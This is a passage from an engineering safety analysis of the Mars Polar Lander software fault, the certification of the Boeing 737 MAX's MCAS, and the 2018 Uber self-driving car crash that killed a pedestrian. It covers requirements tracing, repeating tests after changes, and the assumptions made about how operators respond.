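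Engineers wrote the missing rule to guard against failed sensors and possible false signals, but they did not state that purpose in it. The software specification then left out the rule itself. JPL thought the omission may have led the programmers to let early readings set IndicatorState and to see no need to clear it.

Copying the system requirement into the software specification word for word might not have been enough. A programmer could take "use" to mean "act on", and in that sense the software complied, since it never stopped the engines above 40 metres. It stored an earlier reading and acted on it later. The board's wording reflects this difference. It judged that a unit test (a test of one piece of software on its own) "would" have caught the fault if the specification had required protection from the signals caused by the unfolding legs, but that a test of the 40-metre rule only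 "could" have.

The requirement to start reading the sensors early also contributed to the accident. Engineers wanted the processor load to stay constant throughout the descent because sudden changes had caused trouble on other missions. As a result, the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded. The board concluded in hindsight that it would have been better not to read them above 40 metres. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compares this with Ariane 5's alignment function, which also ran when the rocket did not need it. The lander did need its touchdown software a minute later, though, so the engineers could not simply have deleted it.

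Some people on the project knew about the false signals, which had appeared in a test of the unfolding legs on 16 June 1997. Nobody raised them on 30 June, when the programmers and their reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals, was absent, and the programmers and systems engineers did not know. The mechanical engineers may not have passed on the test result in time. The board also suggested that a systems engineer who did hear of the result might have assumed that the 40-metre rule already dealt with the problem. The rule did so on paper, which would have made the missing sentence harder to notice.

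Leveson argues that the programmers or reviewers might have spotted the gap if the requirement had included its reason. She also objects to the common ban on requirements that say what software must not do, since most safety requirements are easiest to express that way. The lander's loss supports both points. "Do not stop the engines because of a signal from before 40 metres" is much harder to misread than a rule about when to begin using data.

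The project was also short of people and money. NASA's assessment team estimated that the lander and its sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, together cost about $190 million, slightly less than the successful Mars Pathfinder mission alone, and were underfunded by at least 30%. Many of the developers worked 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas had only one person. The JPL board believed these conditions caused communication between groups to break down. Such a breakdown is consistent with one group having a test result that another group needed, but it doesn't explain why this particular sentence was left out.

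### The tests that could have exposed the fault

The unit tests checked the software against its written requirements, so none of them covered the missing sentence. That sentence was also missing from the list of requirements for system testing.

Engineers tested the software with a touchdown sensor stuck on. The software marked the sensor as failed, ignored it, and stopped the engines correctly when another leg signalled touchdown, which gave the team some confidence in the logic. But this test did not cover the false signal from an unfolding leg. The health check at 40 metres can detect a stuck sensor because it is still on, whereas the false signal has ended by then.

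The best opportunity to catch the fault came on 4 June 1998, when the team tested the legs, sensors and touchdown software together by unfolding the legs on the assembled spacecraft. But technicians had connected the sensors wrongly because of an error in a wiring drawing, so the software received no signal as the legs unfolded. The team realized something was wrong when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and the software again received no signal.

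The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software detected a touchdown. This showed that the wires now carried a signal, but because the technicians did not unfold the legs again, they did not learn what the software would do with the signal from an unfolding leg.

JPL wrote that repeating the test "might" have detected the problem. That caution is reasonable, because a false signal in IndicatorState has no visible effect until the software enables shutdown. To see the failure, the team would have had to continue the test past the simulated 40-metre point or inspect the stored variable.

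Leveson warns that once people know about an error, they can always name a test that would have found it, but that it is much harder to show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. Her warning applies less here than usual because the team had already chosen and run the test, and only needed to repeat it with the sensors connected.

After losing Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL had one more chance to catch the error before Mars Polar Lander's landing. It assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong during the descent. Their fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing to them, and they had no concerns afterwards. Their final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing. The experts had identified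 the right hazard, but they checked it against an account of what the software was meant to do. To find the error, someone needed to trace the code by hand or feed it a short false signal.

Engineers found the fault by accident during a test on the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. The engines later shut down too soon, and the engineer's colleagues traced the problem to the software. The button press had produced a brief signal like the one from an unfolding leg.

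The investigation also found an error in the software for switching to a backup radio receiver if the main one failed. After landing, the software could not start the countdown to the switch until it received a command through the main receiver, even if that receiver had failed. Several tests covered the change from descent to surface operations, but in each one engineers sent the lander commands after landing that a failed receiver could not have picked up. The error would probably have caused only a temporary loss of contact, because a later command sequence already stored on board included a switch to the backup.

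### What the next lander changed

NASA cancelled the 2001 landing, but much of that lander's hardware later flew as Phoenix. The 2001 project had already added the missing line of code. Computerworld's *Back to Mars* quotes a Phoenix engineer who blamed a "testing issue" for hiding the sensor problem and said the new team had redone all of that testing.

Earlier review boards had left Phoenix with 42 actions to complete. In *Working With a Team of Zealots & Skeptics*, Goldstein (2013), the project manager, recalls telling the landing team that he would recommend against launching if they did only those 42. He mixed people who had designed the original landing system with people who doubted it. They found more than a dozen further problems. For example, parts of the discarded carrier could have survived entry into the atmosphere and caught up with the lander, so the team reordered its manoeuvres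 to move it out of their way.

Phoenix landed safely on 25 May 2008, which shows that the corrected design could work. The landing can't confirm what happened in 1999, because the team had also corrected many other things.

### Tracing requirements and repeating tests

Requirement flow-down is easy to check with one record for each instruction in the system requirements. Each record should link the instruction to the software requirement, the lines of code that carry it out, and a test that would fail if those lines were wrong. An empty entry means that the work is unfinished. On the lander, the rules for when to start reading the sensors and when to start using their data were in the same paragraph, but only the first reached the software specification.

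Engineers should also trace the code back to the requirements. An engineer who asked which requirement allowed IndicatorState to become TRUE at 1,500 metres would have found none. Any variable that stores a past event is worth checking for what sets it, what clears it, and what can happen in between.

Each record also needs the physical event behind the signal, because "touchdown sensor reads true" can mean that the lander is on the ground, that a leg has just unfolded, or that the sensor has failed. The JPL board recommended documenting the character of every hardware input to the software's decisions and requiring the engineers responsible for the hardware to attend the software reviews. For the sentence that went missing, a complete record might have looked like this:

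| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | No sensor reading from above 40 metres may cause the engines to stop, then or later |
| Physical event | Unfolding legs can trigger a sensor for tens of milliseconds at about 1,500 metres |
| Software requirement | Discard any touchdown indication from before shutdown is enabled |
| Code | Set IndicatorState to FALSE before evaluating each new pair of readings |
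| Test | Send a 30-millisecond signal as the legs unfold, continue below 40 metres, and check that the engines run until a new signal arrives |

The test requires only the software and a simulated sensor. But the length of the signal must come from measurements of real landing legs, so someone must update the record when new results arrive. In June 1997, the mechanical engineers would have had to send the programmers one number.

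NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) advises engineers to rerun tests after they fix a flaw in a test or revise hardware or software, unless they have a clear reason not to. To do this, a team has to know which results depended on the part that changed. When the technicians found the sensor wiring error in June 1998, every result that relied on that wiring became invalid. These results included the footpad check, which they repeated, and the leg-unfolding test, which should have stayed on the list of open tests until they repeated it too.

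## Reassessing a function whose authority and inputs change: Boeing 737 MAX

Changes to flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX should have led Boeing to reassess how much harm the software could do, just as a wiring correction on Mars Polar Lander should have led to a repeat test. Boeing did reconsider the hazard after the largest change, but it kept its original rating, which depended on pilots recognising a malfunction and correcting it within seconds. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and all 346 people on the two aircraft died.

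### What the software was for

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 model, the Next Generation (NG), and sit higher and farther forward. They make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft nears a stall or turns hard, and MCAS restored the heavier feel (FAA, 2020). Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots could switch without simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT, 2019).

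Pilots control the pitch of a 737 with two surfaces on the tail. The control column moves the elevator, and switches on the control wheel move the larger horizontal stabiliser. Pilots use the stabiliser for trim, which means setting it so that they no longer have to push or pull on the column. A badly set stabiliser can overpower the elevator.

MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed a threshold that depended on speed. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. When the reading fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

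On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable this protection while MCAS was operating, because pilots would already be pulling back in the situations MCAS was designed for.

### How its authority grew

A function's authority is how far it can move whatever it controls. In late 2012, Boeing assessed a version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, for use in tight turns at high speed. Flight tests later showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where the same correction requires a larger stabiliser movement. In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 degrees at high speed. KNKT calculated that two uncorrected activations would be enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit of 4.2 degrees.

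The extension also took MCAS from hard turns into 1g flight, in which the aircraft carries only its normal load, according to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review of the aircraft's certification by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. After the change, a false reading from one sensor was enough to start a large nose-down movement during an ordinary climb.

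Raising MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the pilots' speed of response matter much more. The later version moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it took 2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds to reach its limit. A pilot who stopped it after 4 seconds had about 1.1 degrees to correct, and one who took 10 seconds had the full 2.5. If the early version moved at the same rate, it reached its limit in 0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds and stopped, probably before any pilot had reacted.

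Partial corrections also added up, because each activation moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount from wherever it was. If a pilot removes r degrees after each activation, the error after n activations is:

n × (2.5 − r)

If a pilot reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees of stabilizer trim that MCAS applies at each activation, the aircraft is as far out of trim after five activations as it would be after one uncorrected activation.

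### Which assessments Boeing repeated

Aircraft makers use a functional hazard assessment to rate how serious it would be if a function failed or acted when it should not. A malfunction rated "major" may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, one rated "hazardous" at most once in 10 million, and one rated "catastrophic" at most once in a billion.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Under that rating, it did not have to draw a fault tree or analyze the effects of each part's failure, and it could rely on a single sensor. KNKT concluded that the analyses Boeing skipped could have identified the sensor as a single point of failure.

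| Item | What Boeing did as MCAS changed |
|---|---|
| Severity rating | Reviewed it in 2016 and left it at major |
| Repeated activation | Engineers and test pilots discussed it and judged it no worse than one activation |
| Safety assessment of the stabiliser system | Did not update it for the 2.5-degree limit |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Used revision C of the software requirements, whereas the low-speed values came in revision D and the aircraft entered service with revision E |
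| Human factors | Designed no tests for MCAS |
| Pilots' manual | Proposed leaving MCAS out, and the FAA agreed |

It is unclear whether pilots ever tried the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator. One passage of KNKT's report states that they did and rated the result minor, but its findings state that the tests never included that movement. Boeing considered high speed more dangerous, and the limit there had barely changed. Boeing's reasoning is reasonable for a single activation that the pilots promptly correct, but it does not cover repeated large activations.

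JATR found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA. Its description was spread across several documents, many of them revisions of NG paperwork. Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff about MCAS's wider authority, but KNKT thought the FAA's flight control specialists might not have known about it.

The rules for modified aircraft also directed attention away from the sensor. A manufacturer has to examine whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as on the NG, and MCAS did not affect how it worked. On the NG, a false reading could cause a false stall warning and wrong speed and altitude displays, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. JATR recommended that manufacturers also examine whatever affects a change, which would have included the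 sensor.

Boeing had analysed the case in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It treated this double fault, which was potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely, as the worst case, and did not separately analyse a false reading from one sensor while the other still worked. A single false reading was far more likely, and with MCAS installed it could also be catastrophic.

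Whether angle-of-attack faults were rare enough depended on the severity rating. KNKT counted 25 stall warnings on 737s during or soon after take-off over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. Most were due to angle-of-attack faults. KNKT's rough estimate for the MAX, based on a single failure, was one per million hours. Either rate is acceptable for a major malfunction, but both are at least a hundred times too high for a catastrophic one.

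Boeing did rate unintended activation as hazardous in less common flight conditions. But it assumed only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the malfunction itself could happen as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit for hazardous failures. JATR objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting this requirement.

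### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The major rating depended on four assumptions, which Boeing used for all its models and which agreed with FAA guidance:

- Pilots readily notice an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the column.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

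These are assumptions about an interface between a component and a person. They also implied that each activation would start from a correctly trimmed aircraft, which justified treating repeated activations as no worse than one.

KNKT gives the assumed response time as 3 seconds, while JATR gives it as 4, with 1 second to recognise the problem and 3 to react. The figures come from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should wait before correcting a fault they know is coming. JATR traced the 3 seconds back at least to guidance from 1968 and found no studies to support the figures. It cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

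Boeing's simulator tests were also too easy because they left out the false sensor reading that would cause MCAS to move the stabiliser, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing made the simulated stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. But a false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the safety assessment had examined how all these warnings together might affect a crew's choice of procedure.

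Another alert, AOA DISAGREE, would have warned the crew that the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing meant it to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service.

### Three flights with a false reading

The Lion Air aircraft had the fault on the flight before the crash, from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. Its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the stick shaker ran for the entire flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the crew that the aircraft was diving. After 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds, the captain turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again. The crew turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

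The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta as Flight 610:

1. The left stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.
2. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain trimmed it back up, and about 5 seconds later MCAS activated again.
3. The crew extended the flaps for almost 2 minutes, which prevented further activations.
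4. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The captain countered it each time, then handed control to the first officer.
5. The first officer did not trim enough. The force on the column rose to 103 pounds, when the regulations allow at most 75, and the aircraft dived.

According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, it hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

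The captain of Flight 610 pulled back on the column less than 2 seconds after the first activation, well within the assumed time. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for 10 seconds, and on the second activation he took 8 seconds. KNKT pointed out that he was reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS, which the manuals did not mention. His first action could have met a requirement for pilots to "respond within 3 seconds".

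On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered that pilots facing these symptoms use the cutout switches and leave them off. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa four months later, on 10 March 2019:

1. Shortly after lift-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and several alerts followed.
2. With the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain partly corrected it.
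3. MCAS activated again. The captain countered that movement fully, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first one.
4. The crew used the cutout switches. The flight recorder shows another nose-down command that did not move the stabiliser, and the crew reported that trimming by hand did not work.
5. About 32 seconds before impact, two brief trim inputs indicate that the electric motor was on again. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser for the third time, and the aircraft dived.

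All 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators described these events in their preliminary report.

The FAA's order added the assumption that pilots could turn the trim wheel by hand, as they must once they turn off the motor. JATR noted that this becomes harder as speed and the trim error increase. It also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on the wheel, so tests in it could not have shown whether a crew was strong enough.

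### Other causes, and disagreements between investigators

KNKT named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, and several did not involve Boeing. A Florida repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had probably miscalibrated the sensor. The shop used a substitute test instrument without written instructions, and one wrong switch setting on that instrument could introduce the error and prevent the final test from detecting it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the FAA revoked the shop's certificate. Xtra replied that the FAA's action did not show it was responsible for the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

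The engineer who installed the sensor in Denpasar was supposed to test it and record the values. He recorded none, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. The same test revealed the error when Boeing and the NTSB tried it on a deliberately misaligned sensor. The captain of the flight before the accident did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches in his written report, so the next crew had no warning of either.

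KNKT also criticised the crew of Flight 610. The first officer was slow to find the right checklist and did not know the steps he should have memorised, a weakness already noted in his training. The captain handed over control without explaining that he had been trimming constantly. These criticisms are fair, but they don't justify Boeing's assumption, because airlines employ pilots with uneven training and a safety assessment has to allow for them.

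Investigators disagreed more sharply about Flight 302. Ethiopia's final report, released in December 2022, attributed the false reading to an electrical fault. The NTSB replied that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, and that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew's performance. Both sides accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down in response to the false reading. The dispute matters for preventing sensor faults and training pilots, but under either explanation MCAS needed protection against a single false reading.

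The three reviews from 2019 emphasise different failings. The NTSB concentrated on the assumptions about pilots, which FAA guidance allowed. JATR also found that Boeing had broken its own design instructions by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard or add protection. It reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers, and found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf.

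### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Most of the changes either remove an assumption or make it less important.

| Original assumption | Change |
|---|---|
| A false reading from one sensor is tolerable | MCAS compares both sensors and does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Pilots fully correct each activation | MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it |
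| Pilots can hold the nose up with the column | MCAS stops while the elevator still has enough control of the aircraft |
| Pilots can identify the fault among many alerts | AOA DISAGREE works on every MAX, with eight new or revised procedures and extra training |
| Pilots stop other unwanted stabiliser movements in time | The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and can shut down a faulty one |
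| The repair shop calibrates the sensor correctly | The repair manual requires a final independent check |

The sensors differed by about 21 degrees on Flight 610 and 59 degrees on Flight 302, so the new comparison would have blocked MCAS on both flights. The comparison cannot detect two sensors that are wrong by the same amount, just as Ariane 5's second inertial unit could not correct an azimuth that was wrong in both units. In that case, the limits on MCAS's repetition and authority would still protect the aircraft.

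The FAA now required that safe flight after a stabiliser fault not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. It also had Boeing test the remaining demands on pilots more realistically. Airline crews of varied experience flew the simulator alongside Boeing's pilots, and Boeing measured how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up of the trim wheels.

### Changes to the rules

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require a safety assessment of each significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must consider effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times, and the manufacturer must update it after later significant changes. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew.

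In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, based on proposals that an advisory committee had made more than 20 years earlier. JATR had urged the FAA to hurry, calling the existing guidance "geriatric". The rule requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, and it tightens the requirements for faults that can go unnoticed. The rule alone might not have stopped the original MCAS, because Boeing had rated unintended activation as major, and the ban on single failures applies only to conditions correctly identified as catastrophic.

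### A procedure for changes and for human responses

A team should reopen a hazard assessment if any of these changes, even when the function keeps its name and purpose:

- How far, how fast, how long or how often the function can act.
- Which inputs can trigger it, including the removal of a condition that used to limit it.
- What an existing signal controls. The old failure rate may still be right, but the old severity rating may not be.
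- The speeds, loads or phases of use in which it operates.
- What operators know about it, what warnings they get and how they can stop it.
- Any evidence from service that an assumption is false.

The team should then list every document that used the old value and either update it or record why it still holds. On the MAX, the team could have started by searching for "0.6 degrees".

If the assessment relies on a person, the team should also test that response:

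1. Write down the cue, the action, how complete the action must be and the time allowed. For MCAS, this might be "within 4 seconds of the first movement, use the trim switches until the column needs no force, and do so after every activation."
2. Calculate what happens if the response is late, partial or absent, including after several repetitions.
3. Introduce the fault at its source. In this case, that means feeding in a false sensor reading with every system connected, so that the crew gets all the resulting alerts.
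4. Use people who represent the full range of operators, give them only the training and manuals they will have in service, and do not tell them which fault is coming.
5. Record the slowest and least complete responses as well as the average.
6. If those responses lead to a serious outcome, change the design first and rely on warnings or training only for the risk that remains.

Such tests can disprove an assumption with a handful of crews, but supporting one takes far more. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 10 million flight hours, and the aircraft crashes unless the crew recovers. To keep crashes to at most one per billion flight hours, crews may fail to recover at most once in 100 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 crews who all recover, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Comparing the reading with that of the second sensor already on the aircraft removes most of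 the need for this evidence.

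## Checking perception, prediction and braking together: the 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, seven months before the Lion Air crash, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. As in the Lion Air crash, the system relied on a person to act in time when the software could not, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car.

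The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Yet the car never slowed down for her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces this to how the parts of the system worked together and how Uber supervised its tests.

### How the driving system worked

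The software worked as a chain of three stages. Perception used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find and track objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Prediction gave each object a goal that suited its label, such as following a traffic lane, and combined this with the object's earlier positions to work out where it might go. Planning then chose a speed and a course that would keep the car clear of these objects. Engineers call such a chain a learned stack when some or all of its stages learn from data.

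The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the prediction rules that mattered that night:

- If an object's label changed, prediction ignored its earlier positions and started again.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. Prediction treated it as standing still, and the car ignored it unless it was directly in the way.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. Prediction could still infer a crossing path from the person's movement, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

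Uber also limited the software's braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 g, and a maximum jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

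If the hazard was still there after one second, the software checked again whether braking within the limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It did not use maximum braking merely to make a collision less severe.

### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance left (m) | Label | Predicted path and response |
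|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 110 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | 102 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 82 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | 76 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | 74 to 52 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
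| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | 0.3 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

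The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

The distances were calculated from the recorded speeds, working backwards from the impact. They are 2 or 3% longer than the two the NTSB gives, which are 107 metres at 5.6 seconds before impact and 74 metres at 3.9 seconds.

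### Why the software did not predict her path

By 4.2 seconds before impact, the sensors had tracked Herzberg for 1.4 seconds as she walked towards the car's lane. Then her label changed from "other" to "vehicle", and the prediction software treated her as a new object that was standing still. After 0.3 seconds, it had enough new positions to predict movement. Because vehicles usually follow their lane, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The label then changed several more times in about a second, and none of the resulting predictions had her crossing in front of the car.

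A simple prediction that ignored the labels would have done better. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, about 6 metres from the kerb according to the NTSB's lane widths, so she had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second. The car's lane began about 4.1 metres farther on. At that speed she would reach it 2.3 seconds later, about 1.6 seconds before impact, which is close to the 1.5 seconds at which the software found an object partly in the lane. The estimate is rough because the road widens there, but extending her path in a straight line would have given a warning when the car was about 75 metres away.

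At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label was "other" again, so the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. Three-tenths of a second later, the label changed to "bicycle", which was still wrong, but the predicted path now lay fully in the car's lane and the software detected the coming collision.

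Prediction relied on perception to give each object the same label from one moment to the next. A test of perception alone, scored by the share of correct labels, would have counted Herzberg's changing labels as a few errors, without showing that each change also erased the evidence that she was moving.

The software's failure to assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk is harder to excuse, because Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators also told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. As with the false signals from Mars Polar Lander's legs, some people on the project knew about a condition the software's design did not account for.

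### What the braking limits cost

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and had about 22.3 metres left. At a constant deceleration a, a car moving at speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 metres

Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would therefore not have stopped the car in time. But it would have reduced the speed at the point of impact to:

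√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph

At that speed the car would have had only about a fifth of its energy at 39 mph. After the one-second suppression, about 3.6 metres remained, and even instant braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the car only to about 37 mph. On these figures, the suppression raised the impact speed by about 20 mph.

Because of the jerk limit, the software could not have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, so the suppression made much less difference. If braking builds up by 5 m/s² every second, it takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained. After t seconds, the car would have lost 5t²/2 metres per second of speed. It would have reached Herzberg after about 1.23 seconds, slowed by only 3.8 metres per second, and hit her at about 35 mph.

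| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| One second of suppression, then 7 m/s² instantly | 37 mph |
| No suppression, building up to 7 m/s² at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| No suppression, building up to 7 m/s² at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later jerk limit) | 23 mph |
| No suppression, 7 m/s² instantly | 17 mph |
| No suppression, 0.92 g instantly | Stops with less than 2 metres to spare |

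The last row uses the average braking that Tempe police found the car capable of on that road.

These calculations assume a level road, brakes that respond to commands without delay, and no steering. Except in the first row, they also ignore the car's gentle slowing for the turn. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³ from that initial slowing of about 1 m/s², the calculated impact speed is about 31 mph instead of 35. The calculations also treat Herzberg as stationary. With instant braking at 7 m/s², the car would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, when she would have been about 0.8 metres farther across, so it might have struck her less squarely or missed her.

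Removing the suppression but keeping the original jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 to 8 mph. Uber had to change both rules to gain much from immediate braking.

Together, the rules also meant that a small delay in predicting a collision with a real, stationary obstacle could make the difference between a full stop and almost no braking. From about 44.6 mph, stopping within both limits takes about 42 metres, which the car had until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted the collision before then, it could have stopped the car within its limits. If it predicted the collision later, the situation counted as an emergency and braking had to wait a second. By then the car would be some 20 metres closer, and a hazard still in its path would require even harder braking. The software would therefore brake hard after the suppression only if the hazard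 had eased in the meantime.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two sources.

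Those interface problems were real, but Uber's software did not do everything that Volvo's systems could. It braked less hard, and it did not brake when braking could only reduce the force of a collision rather than prevent it. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing their capabilities removed a layer of protection.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own warning and braking systems active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before. Without any response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 variations, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop.

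Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the scene on a closed course with a standard XC90 of the same year and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Together, the two tests are good evidence that Volvo's system would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

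### The operator

Uber expected the operator to watch the road with hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. But the operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where the phone lay. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

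The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Herzberg came into a driver's normal field of view when the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of then could have stopped in time. This estimate is cautious, because the car had 74 metres left and needed about 21 to stop, which leaves 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds at 44 mph, before the driver had to brake.

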